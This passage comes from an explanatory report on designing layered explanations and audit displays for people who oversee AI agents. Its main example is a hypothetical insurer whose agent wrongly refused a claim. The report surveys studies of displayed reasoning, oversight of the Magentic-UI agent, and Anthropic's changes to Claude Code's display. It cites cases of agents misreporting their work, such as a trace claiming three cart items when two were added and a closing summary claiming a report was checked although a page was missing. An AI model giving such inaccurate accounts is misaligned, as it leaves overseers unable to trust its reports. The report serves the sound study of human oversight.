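The sample of claims in which handlers enter their own view first can also show how much surprise affects whether they read the records. If handlers open 20% of the records when the agent disagrees with them and 1% when it agrees, they are reading mostly because they are surprised. The insurer would then need another way to get wrong recommendations examined when the handler finds them convincing.

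### Testing two explanations together

Changing one thing at a time can fail when two causes operate at once, because the terms of the inequality multiply. Take refused claimants with €400 at stake and a 10% chance that the refusal is wrong. Suppose the present record would reveal an error to 5% of those who read it and a rewritten one to 40%, and that a challenge succeeds 10% of the time now but 50% of the time if an independent reviewer hears it. The expected gains from reading are:

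| | Present appeal | Independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Present record | €0.20 | €1.00 |
| Rewritten record | €1.60 | €8.00 |

Reading the record costs €2. If the insurer only rewrites the record or only improves the appeal, reading still isn't worth that. After testing each change separately, the insurer might conclude that neither the record nor the appeal caused the problem, although together they caused all of it.

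The insurer should therefore compare all four combinations. With 3,000 refusals a month, each group would have 750 claimants, and chance would typically move the difference between two open rates by about one percentage point. A rise from 3% to 6% would probably be real, but a rise from 3% to 4% could easily be due to chance. The refusal letter has to mention the changes, or they can't affect who opens the record. Giving some claimants a better appeal than others is hard to justify for long, so the insurer could introduce the changes at different times in different regions and offer both to everyone afterwards.

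## Deciding how much detail to show

Even if the insurer's changes get handlers to open decision records, the handlers still have to notice what is wrong, and the amount of detail on the screen may help or hinder them. A full record takes six minutes to read, while a one-line summary takes a few seconds. The full record is worth the extra time only if people judge decisions better after reading it, and experiments have so far provided little evidence that they do.

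### Ten logic problems

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested three levels of detail with 559 people in the United States. Each person solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw its full displayed reasoning before each answer, and the third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The researchers chose five problems the AI got right and five it got wrong, so copying every answer would have given a score of 5.

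| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The summary made no measurable difference to people's scores, but it raised their trust in an AI that was wrong half the time. People who saw the full reasoning did worse than the other two groups but thought they had done just as well. They scored less than half a point above what they would have got by copying every AI answer, while the other groups scored more than a point above it. Neither the summary nor the full reasoning helped people tell which of their answers were wrong. In every group, people were only about five or six points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in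 their right answers than in their wrong ones.

Participants' comments suggest why. Of those who saw the full reasoning, 35% used the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. Only 21% worked out their own answer before comparing it with the AI's, compared with 29% of those who saw summaries. About one in ten found the full reasoning a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it. Yet the three groups rated the task similarly demanding, so an insurer that asked its handlers whether a display was too much work might not discover that it was making their decisions worse.

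Something other than the length of the reasoning may have lowered the scores. The full-reasoning group used gpt-oss-20b, an open model that displays all its reasoning, while the other two groups used GPT-5, which provides only summaries. Both models solved five of the ten problems, but one model's reasoning may be more persuasive or more confusing than the other's. People in the full-reasoning group also had to press a button to see the answer after the reasoning, whereas the summary and the answer appeared together. Fernandes and colleagues expected the button to help by giving people a chance to think for themselves, so they regard the drop in scores as a cautious estimate. But a long argument might also have persuaded people before they saw the answer. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to show one model's full reasoning to some people and a summary of the same reasoning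 to others, in the same order.

The comparison between summaries and bare answers doesn't have the first problem, since both groups used GPT-5. This result is firmer, though modest. Summaries increased trust but did not improve judgement.

These participants read the AI's argument for its own answer, which corresponds to entry 6 in the log of the refused claim. They saw nothing like entries 1 and 4, where the logging software recorded two page counts that don't match. The experiment is a reason to be wary of displaying an agent's reasoning, but it doesn't show whether displaying tool results would help.

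### An apartment with three bathrooms

An older series of experiments found a similar problem even when the screen showed far less text. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants could see how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Others saw the same predictions without the workings.

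The researchers made up the last test case, a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1.05 million for the bathrooms and predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was far too high. People who could see how the model worked corrected this less than people who couldn't. Those with the simplest transparent version, which used only two facts about each apartment, estimated $1.48 million on average. They were also the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they accepted an obvious mistake even though they understood the model well.

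The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices typical of the whole country. It disappeared in an experiment where people wrote down their own price before they saw the model. In another experiment, it disappeared among people who saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. They corrected the mistake about equally well with or without the workings.

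Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd apartment because the model's workings overloaded them with information. They also considered whether having to guess the model's prediction first, as participants did in the first two experiments, had pulled participants' own predictions towards that guess. The experiment with the warning left out the guessing, and people who saw the workings but no warning still did worse. This supports the overload explanation, although much of the evidence comes from a single invented apartment.

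For the insurer, the equivalent warning would be "The claimant sent 2 pages; the agent received 1." On this evidence, that one line would help a handler more than another page about how the agent reached its recommendation.

### Watches, ultrasound images and shift plans

Newer studies have tried shorter explanations and professional users, but most of them did not measure whether people caught more errors.

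Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, showed 44 people recommendations on a simulated smartwatch, such as opening a particular app. An explanation came either as free text or as four short items: the goal, activity, object and location that the AI had inferred. Free text delayed people's decisions more than twice as much as the four items did, and people found the items easier to read. They tended to be less satisfied with the items, though, because they wanted more detail. When the four items were always on display, people accepted about seven percentage points more recommendations than with free text or no explanation. The researchers did not score whether accepting was the right choice, so this increase could be good or bad. If short explanations made claims handlers approve more of everything, the insurer's problem would get worse.

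In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed ultrasound images of breast tissue, first without AI and then with its diagnosis. Later rounds added the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally the location with areas of high and low confidence. The added detail did not measurably change how mentally demanding the clinicians found the task. Stress rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale when the location first appeared. But all the clinicians went through the levels in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected both measures. The study also does not report accuracy for each level of detail.

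Rezaeian and colleagues found that clinicians were 1.5 percentage points less accurate when the AI displayed high confidence than when it gave no confidence figure, and they attribute this to overreliance. Accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the AI displayed low confidence, yet they treat that drop as possibly due to chance. For both statements to hold, the first estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the second, which is hard to believe of the same clinicians doing the same task. If the two significance values were swapped by mistake, the estimates become almost equally precise. Only the low-confidence drop would then need explaining, and those images may simply have been harder to diagnose. The study is therefore poor evidence that displaying high confidence makes clinicians careless.

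The closest comparison to a claims office is shift planning on a hospital ward. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, an AI that suggested changes to a shift plan. The staff wore eye-tracking glasses while they judged six suggestions with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

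| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions and reasons (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 (average) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in their decisions, from 1 to 7 (average) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons partly replaced people's own checking of the plan. Some shift in attention was to be expected, because the reasons added text to the screen for people to read, but their attention moved away from the plan they were judging. Nobody scored whether each suggestion deserved acceptance, so the study doesn't show whether looking less at the plan led to worse decisions. A handler who reads "Old staining indicates a slow leak" instead of the plumber's report would also be relying on the reason rather than checking the evidence,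 and in that case it would cost the claimant €1,840.

The same study also tested a detail that many readers misread. The AI's forecast of staff absences included a shaded band that was wider when the forecast was less certain. Many participants looked for the highest point of the band instead of its widest. When participants were asked to name the days with the most uncertain forecast, on average only a quarter of the days they named were right, even though a note explained how to read the band. Their confidence in their decisions was about one point lower with the band than without it.

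*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that the size and structure of explanations influence mental effort, but only one of the papers it covers looked at how that effort affects whether people find an explanation useful.

### The "transparency paradox"

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a theory of why explanations sometimes help and sometimes harm. They treat a person's sense of control as a kind of battery. Explanations use it up, and when the charge falls too low, the person stops engaging. If *I* is the amount of information, from 0 to 5, the battery's average rate of change is:

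**0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²**

The battery slowly charges at level 1, where the rate is 0.04, and drains at level 4, where it is −0.26. The switch comes at about level 1.5. In a second formula, decision quality rises with information and then falls. Margondai and Mouloua put the best level at about 2 and recommend systems that show less as people tire.

The idea is reasonable, but its numbers do not hold together. With the values given in the paper, the quality formula is 10 × I × e^(−0.04 × I²), which peaks at about 3.5. The quality figures the paper prints are quite different:

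| Information level | Quality calculated from the formula | Quality printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 17.0 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 2.3 |

A designer who used the formula would show nearly twice as much as one who used the printed figures.

The theory's links to earlier experiments are also weak. Margondai and Mouloua write that physicians achieved 55% with explanations of a whole model and 81–87% with explanations of single predictions. They cite a 2021 paper by Wanner and colleagues, but that paper is about the trade-off between how accurate machine-learning models are and how explainable people find them, not how well physicians decide. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues for the rise and fall in quality, but it tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice and did not compare a range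 of amounts of explanation.

The simulations that Margondai and Mouloua present as validation involved no human participants. They chose the settings to reproduce a rise and fall, so finding that pattern in the output is not evidence for it. The simulations confirm at most that the computer solved some of the equations correctly. Fernandes and colleagues tested people and found that the group shown full reasoning scored worst, but they found no difference in reported workload between that group and the others. If too much detail does harm, people may not feel overloaded at the time. An insurer should not use this theory to set its level of detail until somebody has tested it.

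### The case for showing everything

There are still good arguments for full disclosure. Whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out, and a reader who has only the summary cannot check that decision. In the refused claim, the agent's closing message was a summary that left out the one fact that mattered. A claimant has even more reason to want the original entries when the summary's author gains from the outcome, as an insurer does from refusing a claim.

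Experts also need different material from other readers. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that recommends changing a drug dose and shows how much each fact contributed: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. These figures help people who validate or audit a model, while a nurse needs to know why the change makes medical sense for this patient. Meske and colleagues based their proposals partly on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and did not test whether either kind of explanation improves decisions. But the investigation of the refused claim supports the point that experts need different material, because nobody could have rerun the case from a summary.

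The most persuasive argument against shortening the record is that nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. A designer who shortened it last year would probably have removed the page count, because it is dull and correct in almost every claim. In Michigan, the important detail was how the agency had spread a person's wages over the weeks of a quarter. A summary that reported only total earnings would have left this out.

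These are arguments for keeping every detail and making it accessible. The experiments concern what happens when the detail is on the screen during a decision. An insurer can accept both by storing the full record, giving readers access to it and choosing carefully what they see first. But a company can abuse that choice by putting an awkward entry behind a link that it knows 97% of people will not open.

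### What people must be told

EU law also limits how far an organisation can rely on disclosing everything. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the EU Court of Justice had to decide what that meant.

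It held that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. People have this right so that they can understand an automated decision and challenge it, and most cannot do that with a formula.

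Suppose a company calculates a credit score by starting at 500 points, adding 20 for each year at the current address, and subtracting 25 for each late payment, and it refuses anyone below 560. An applicant who receives only this formula doesn't know what the company entered for her. If the company tells her that it counted four years and one late payment, she can work out that she scored 500 + 80 − 25 = 555. If it adds that without the late payment she would have scored 580 and passed, she knows which fact to check. The court similarly suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Real scores can have hundreds of terms, which makes the formula alone even less useful.

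The court said that a company that objects to giving an explanation because it would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body, not the company, then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

The GDPR right covers automated decisions, and it may still apply to the refused home insurance claim even though an employee approved the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily, and an approval after 11 seconds looks like heavy reliance. Article 86 of the AI Act separately gives people the right to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers most of the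 high-risk systems in Annex III and applies when a decision based on one of them significantly and adversely affects the person.

Under the ruling, an organisation can still hand over the whole log, but doing so may not count as an explanation. A useful letter to the claimant with the ruined floor would say: "We read one page of your plumber's report, which mentioned old staining. We would have paid if the report had described a sudden break." She has both pages of the report, so she could answer the same day.

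### Choosing by reader and task

A workable rule is to show a detail up front if the reader can use it to check the decision with less work than deciding the case again, and to keep everything else easy to open. By this rule, a handler should see the two page counts right away, since comparing them takes 20 seconds. The agent's sentence about staining can be left out of the first view, because checking it means reading the plumber's report, which is most of the work of deciding the claim.

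| Reader and task | Show first | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Handler, deciding whether to approve | The documents and any mismatch between entries, then the agent's recommendation | Fair. Warnings and making one's own judgement first both helped in the apartment experiments. |
| Claimant, deciding whether to appeal | The ground, the facts used, and what would have changed the result | The court ruling, where it applies. None of these experiments tested whether people find more errors this way. |
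| Developer or investigator, looking for a cause | The full record, with a search function | Practical experience of investigations, but no experiment. |
| Auditor, looking for patterns | The same few fields for every claim, and full records for a sample | Reasoning alone. |

The right amount of detail depends on the task as much as on the reader. Assume, as before, that 2% of decisions are wrong, that a full reading takes six minutes and reveals 40% of the errors, and that comparing page counts takes 20 seconds and reveals 10%. In an hour, a handler can read 10 full records and find an average of 0.08 errors, or compare page counts on 180 records and find 0.36. The short check finds more than four times as many errors per hour, but even if handlers applied it to every claim, they would find only 40 of the month's 400 wrong decisions, compared with 160 by full reading. A handler with a queue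 should therefore have the short check, and an investigator who must not miss the cause should have the full record.

The strongest evidence is for leaving the AI's own reasoning off the screen, because displaying it does not reliably help people catch the AI's mistakes and can make them trust the AI more. The main counterevidence is the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. That result is consistent with the rule, but none of these studies gave claims handlers a real audit log, so the insurer should treat the rule as a starting point and test it with seeded errors.

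If handlers now find 40% of the errors in the records they read, the insurer needs about 400 seeded records with each version of the display to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 50%. At six minutes per record, testing two versions takes about 80 hours. The insurer should mix in correct decisions, because a display full of warnings may also lead handlers to overturn refusals that were right.

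## Building layered and on-demand explanations

A layered explanation starts with a short account and links to progressively more detailed ones, down to the raw log. An on-demand explanation appears only when the reader asks for it. Many products combine the two by showing each further layer only when the reader clicks. Few people at the hypothetical insurer click on anything, so the insurer has to decide which layers open automatically as well as what each layer contains.

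Designers call revealing detail gradually progressive disclosure. Springer and Whittaker (2019), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied it with a system that estimated the emotional tone of people's writing. People expected a version that revealed more of its workings to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. The extra feedback seemed to distract them and disrupt the simple rules they had formed about how the system worked. Springer and Whittaker suggested starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors, and adding detail later. That may suit people who are getting used to a harmless tool, but a claims handler needs to see signs of an error first.

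### Designing the layers

1. List the decisions the reader has to make. The handler can approve the refusal, pay the claim, ask for more evidence or pass the case to a colleague. The claimant can accept the refusal, send a missing document or appeal.
2. Put in the first layer only what could change one of those decisions. A handler can do nothing with a model's version number, so it belongs further down, although a developer would want it at the top.
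3. Link every statement to its log entry. The software should take counts, times and results directly from the log, and put anything the agent wrote in quotation marks. Where no entry supports a statement, the display should admit it.
4. Choose what opens the next layer: a click, a refusal, low confidence or an unusual case.

For the handler of the refused claim, the result could look like this:

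| Layer | What the handler sees | Log entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Result and main reason | Recommendation: refuse €1,840 under clause 4.2 (gradual leaks). | 3, 6 |
| | Part of the claimant's evidence did not reach the agent. | 1, 4 |
| 2. Assumptions and missing evidence | Plumber's report: 2 pages received, text of 1 page returned. | 1, 4 |
| | Photos: 4 received, no record that the agent opened them. | 1, no later entry |
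| | Assumption: "Old staining indicates a slow leak." | 6 |
| | Not established: when the leak began. | No entry |
| 3. Steps with sources | 09:14:05. Policy lookup: active; 4.1 covers sudden escape of water, 4.2 excludes gradual leaks. | 3, policy |
| | 09:14:09. Document reader: "staining around the joint, probably of some age". | 4, plumber's report |
| | 09:14:11. Fraud check: 0.08, below the threshold of 0.60. | 5 |
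| | 09:14:15. Agent recommends refusal. | 6 |
| 4. Raw log | All eight entries exactly as stored, with hashes, version numbers and the original files. | 1–8 |

For the claimant, the first layer is the refusal letter, so the missing page has to be mentioned there.

A mismatch in layer 2 is only a reason to look further. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes turning traces into structured reports that people without technical training can inspect, but cautions that a mismatch between an agent's behaviour and the evidence in its trace does not by itself establish that a tool failed. The second page of the plumber's report could have been an invoice, so layer 2 should direct the handler to check that page rather than tell them to pay.

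Other designs divide a trace in a similar way. VibeTrace, the system in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), lets users of coding agents move from the overall task down to single actions. If they redirect the agent at some step, VibeTrace shows the original and new courses of action side by side. *AgentTrace* (March 2026) is designed for ordinary users, who are more like the claimant than like a programmer.

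### Choosing what opens the next layer

| What opens layer 2 | Errors it can bring to light | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A click | Those the reader already suspects | Nearly all, if 3% of readers click |
| A refusal | Those among the 300 wrong refusals | The 100 wrong payments |
| Low confidence | Borderline decisions, if past figures have matched outcomes | Those caused by evidence the agent never received |
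| An unusual case | Mismatches that somebody wrote a rule for | Faults that nobody foresaw |

In the case of the ruined floor, either the refusal or the page mismatch would have opened layer 2. Low confidence might not have, because a confidence figure can reflect only the evidence the agent had.

If layer 2 performs like the 20-second page-count check, opening it for all 3,000 refusals would add about 17 hours of reading a month and reveal 30 of the 300 wrong refusals, or one every 33 minutes. This assumes that handlers read layer 2 when it is open, but the handler who took 11 seconds could have approved the refusal without reading it.

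For a few serious mismatches, the insurer could make the handler select "I have read page 2" or "I have asked for page 2" before approving. If it also did this for every unopened photo, handlers would soon click through the question without thinking. Adding the photos made almost no difference when the investigator reran this claim, so the insurer should give them a line in layer 2 but not interrupt the handler about them.

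Even an explanation layer that opens at the right moment may change only what people see. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers, in which the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

### Three studies of Magentic-UI

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful test of such displays. Its three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

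The first study used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Participants supervised three tasks at once. Together with the agent, they got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a line in the trace that reported three items added to the cart, although the cart held only two.

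Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result, and some had doubts but didn't follow up on them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, participants judged finished tasks with three shorter displays:

- **Flowchart** showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
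- **Citation** justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. If the task was to find the price of a train on a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains.

The full trace remained available with all three. Eight of the 12 people had also taken part in the first study.

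| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |
| Average rank by preference, with 1 the best of four | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The ordinary display came last in preference, with an average rank of 3.00, but first when eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking. Participants apparently thought the long trace was useful but still preferred not to read it.

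The detection rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. The gap of six judgements could be due to chance or to differences between the tasks. Each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The Specification's 15 detections could, for example, come from 11 people finding one easy error and four finding the other. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks weren't balanced. The Specification also took about a third longer, so some of its advantage may come from the extra time.

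The third study tested a new display built around the Specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary display. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
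| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply the counts in the second row, which are more sobering than the overall accuracy. People recognised the same number of wrong answers with each display. Overall accuracy was higher with the new display only because nobody rejected a right answer with it, while people did so twice with the ordinary one. When people missed an error, they were more than a point more confident with the new display.

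With only 24 wrong answers per display, the true detection rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The plausible range for the time saved includes zero, and the range for the rise in confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a clearer gain in speed from an even smaller group. Eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about agents' traces with the new tool, compared with 145 seconds with an existing one. But the questions were about facts such as what the agent had done and produced, or how it had spent its time. Finding these facts faster helps an investigator, but it doesn't mean that a handler will notice a wrong decision.

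### Why a sensible process misled people

Small studies are better at showing what mistakes people make than at measuring how common those mistakes are. In the second study, six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The Flowchart, which emphasized the process most, had the lowest detection rate.

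A flowchart can show that an agent opened the right page without showing that the agent misread it. The agent that refused the water claim looked up the policy, consulted the plumber's report, checked for fraud and made a recommendation. A careful handler would take the same steps, and the flowchart would look the same if the document reader had returned both pages.

Sensible steps are weak evidence because they are nearly as common in wrong decisions as in right ones. Suppose the steps look sensible in 95% of right decisions and 90% of wrong ones, and the page counts disagree in 0.1% of right decisions and 10% of wrong ones. A handler who starts with a 2% chance of error should then revise it as follows:

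| What the handler sees | Chance that the decision is wrong |
|---|---|
| Sensible steps | 0.02 × 0.90 ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 1.9% |
| Page counts that disagree | 0.02 × 0.10 ÷ (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 67% |

The sensible steps should hardly reassure the handler, but the mismatch means that a routine approval is probably an error. On these figures, the mismatch would appear in about 60 of the month's 20,000 claims, few enough to justify interrupting the handler each time.

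Some participants felt lost with the Specification, which leaves out the process altogether, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the Flowchart and twice for the Citation. That is a good reason to keep the steps in layer 3, linked to the statements above them.

The new display in the third study may itself have misled people. The researchers prepared its checklist by hand, but they based it on the agent's account in the trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. One participant objected that a tick made the system look "100% confident".

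A checklist made this way for the water claim would have a green tick beside "Plumber's report checked", because the agent claimed in its closing message that it had checked the report. The four-layer example avoids this problem by taking both page counts from the logging software, not from the agent's own summary.

Participants valued the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant preferred the Specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". Layer 2 is meant to supply that kind of information. But an agent's list can't be relied on to be complete, because the agent may not notice that it is making an assumption.

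### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Anthropic faced the same design problem with Claude Code, which used to display the name of each file it read. By early 2026, it was grouping these actions into lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". Anthropic (2026) mentions the collapsed groups in its changelog for 27 January.

After developers objected, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team defended the change on Hacker News. He wrote that the first version of Claude Code could work unattended for less than 30 seconds, but the agent now often ran for minutes, hours or days. The resulting output could overwhelm a terminal, the text window where many developers use the tool. He described the shorter display as progressive disclosure and said Anthropic's staff had tried it for over a month. He said most users preferred it but gave no figures.

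This defence has some merit. Cat Wu, who heads product for Claude Code, told the blogger Simon Willison that when the tool first came out, she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused. Checking every step makes less sense when an agent takes hundreds of steps and gets most of them right.

The developers who objected wanted to see file names, not hundreds of steps. Several asked what anyone was supposed to do with the number of files. One, a chief technology officer, explained that files with "payment" in their names could belong to quite different parts of a business. He wanted to take a few seconds to check that the agent had started in the right place, then turn to other work. Others used the names to stop the agent early if it was going wrong, which saved the cost of letting it continue.

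The main weakness of the new line, "Read 3 files", is that it gives no expected number, so a developer can't tell whether any files are missing. A claims handler who reads "1 of 2 pages" can see that a page is missing. Listing the file names would have taken little more space, and a developer who knew the code could have checked them at a glance.

Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode, an existing setting that had displayed far more detail. It now showed the file names, while the agent's reasoning and other output moved behind a keyboard shortcut. The software company Tessl noted that the names were still available. But people who remembered the old verbose mode kept rejecting it as too long, and Cherny had to keep explaining that it had changed. He eventually agreed that "we probably should have renamed it".

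In a reply to Boris Cherny's post, a developer who uses a screen reader explained that sighted people can skip unwanted text, while a screen reader speaks it line by line. The change had left the developer to choose between "no information" and "all information". Blind handlers or claimants would have the same problem if an insurer's second layer were too long, or if they could open it only by spotting a small symbol.

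On 17 February, Anthropic began displaying the current file or search pattern under the summary line while the agent worked. This helped people watching at the time, but not those who came back later. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an unofficial modification, puts the file names back into the finished line. According to its description, the program already had the names and discarded them when the line collapsed.

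Too many layers can also make a record harder to follow. In *Feedback and Bug Report*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complains of now having to find, open, navigate and close sections labelled "Worked for 15m". Previously, the user could scroll through the chat to see which files had changed and in what order. The insurer should therefore offer one command that opens the whole record in time order.

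### Hiding the agent's reasoning

Anthropic also stopped showing the agent's reasoning by default. From 1 April, Claude Code summarized it in interactive sessions only if the user changed a setting. Cherny said that the company hid the reasoning "since most people don't look at it", and that skipping the summaries made the tool respond faster. He stressed that the model still reasoned as before.

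Some users replied that they did read the reasoning. One used it to stop the agent when it was going in the wrong direction, or to work out what to change after a failure. Another had written software that interrupted the agent whenever its reasoning included certain words, such as "pragmatic", which in that user's experience was a sign of a poor fix. Others thought the reasoning was unreliable. They cited Anthropic's research, which found that models often leave out what influenced their answers, and one had seen confused reasoning followed by the right action. The complaints continued into May, when customers raised the missing reasoning at workshops in London, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

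A detail can be worth showing even if few people read it. Suppose that summaries delay each of 1,000 sessions by five seconds, a total of 83 minutes. If 3% of users read them and one reader in ten avoids a half-hour mistake, they save 90 minutes. The summaries then save slightly more time than they take, although 97% of users ignore them. With slightly different numbers they wouldn't, so Anthropic's decision could be right, but "most people don't look at it" is not enough to show that.

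Judging by controlled tests of displayed reasoning, Anthropic had a better case for hiding the reasoning than for hiding file names. A file name records something the agent did, and a knowledgeable user can check it in a second, while reasoning takes far longer to check.

Cherny mentioned that while the reasoning was hidden, the transcripts stored on users' own computers would not contain it either. Users could still find the file names in a deeper layer, but they had no such layer where they could open the reasoning afterwards. An insurer can reasonably keep entry 6 off a handler's screen, but if it also stops storing the entry, an investigator can no longer compare the agent's stated reason with the results of a rerun.

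### Who asks for an explanation

On-demand explanations work best for people who know what they are looking for. The developers who missed the file names after they were removed knew which files the agent should have been reading. A beginner would have learned little from the names and probably wouldn't have noticed the change.

People also tend to leave settings as they find them. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. The company added notices and a visible selector, but most people stayed on the lower level, and Anthropic reversed the change in April. Some of those people may have been satisfied. But one developer in the discussion with Cherny learned of the new default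 only after the quality of the work fell, and estimated losing about a day as a result. If an insurer adds a "Why?" button, many people who would benefit from it will probably never press it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) seems at first to support on-demand explanations. In its experiment, 199 people tried to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with advice from a simulated AI. Three designs were meant to make people think first. Depending on the design, participants had to click to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who generally enjoy demanding thought benefited more.

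In that experiment, people had to ask for the advice itself. A typical claims screen instead shows the recommendation immediately and puts the evidence behind a click, so the handler sees an answer before having a reason to think about the claim. To copy the experiment, the insurer would have to show the claim documents first and withhold the recommendation until the handler had entered a view or asked for it.

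Later results suggest that making people pause to think would help less than one might hope. In the student-dropout study by Spillner and colleagues, all participants made their own prediction first, and many still hardly looked at the explanation. In the logic-problem experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, having to press a button for the answer did not prevent low scores. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose adding such a pause to their display but have not tested it.

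The claimants who most need an explanation may not know there is anything to ask about. Suppose 100 of the 300 wrongly refused claimants suspect a mistake and 40% of them open the explanation, while 2% of the other 200 do. Then 44 people open it. If 30 of the 300 refusals involve a missing page, only about four of those claimants will find out, whereas a sentence in the letter would tell all 30. The insurer should send people any fact they could not have known to ask for, and save the on-demand layers for what they might want to know next.

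It also shouldn't treat a lack of requests as a sign that people are content. If 5% of the 2,700 rightly refused claimants open the explanation too, the refusals divide like this:

| | Refusals | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant opened the explanation | 179 | 44 | 25% |
| Claimant did not | 2,821 | 256 | 9% |

A refusal is nearly three times as likely to be wrong when the claimant asks about it, so a request is a useful sign of a possible error. But nobody asked about 256 of the 300 wrong refusals.

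## Checking that a summary matches the log

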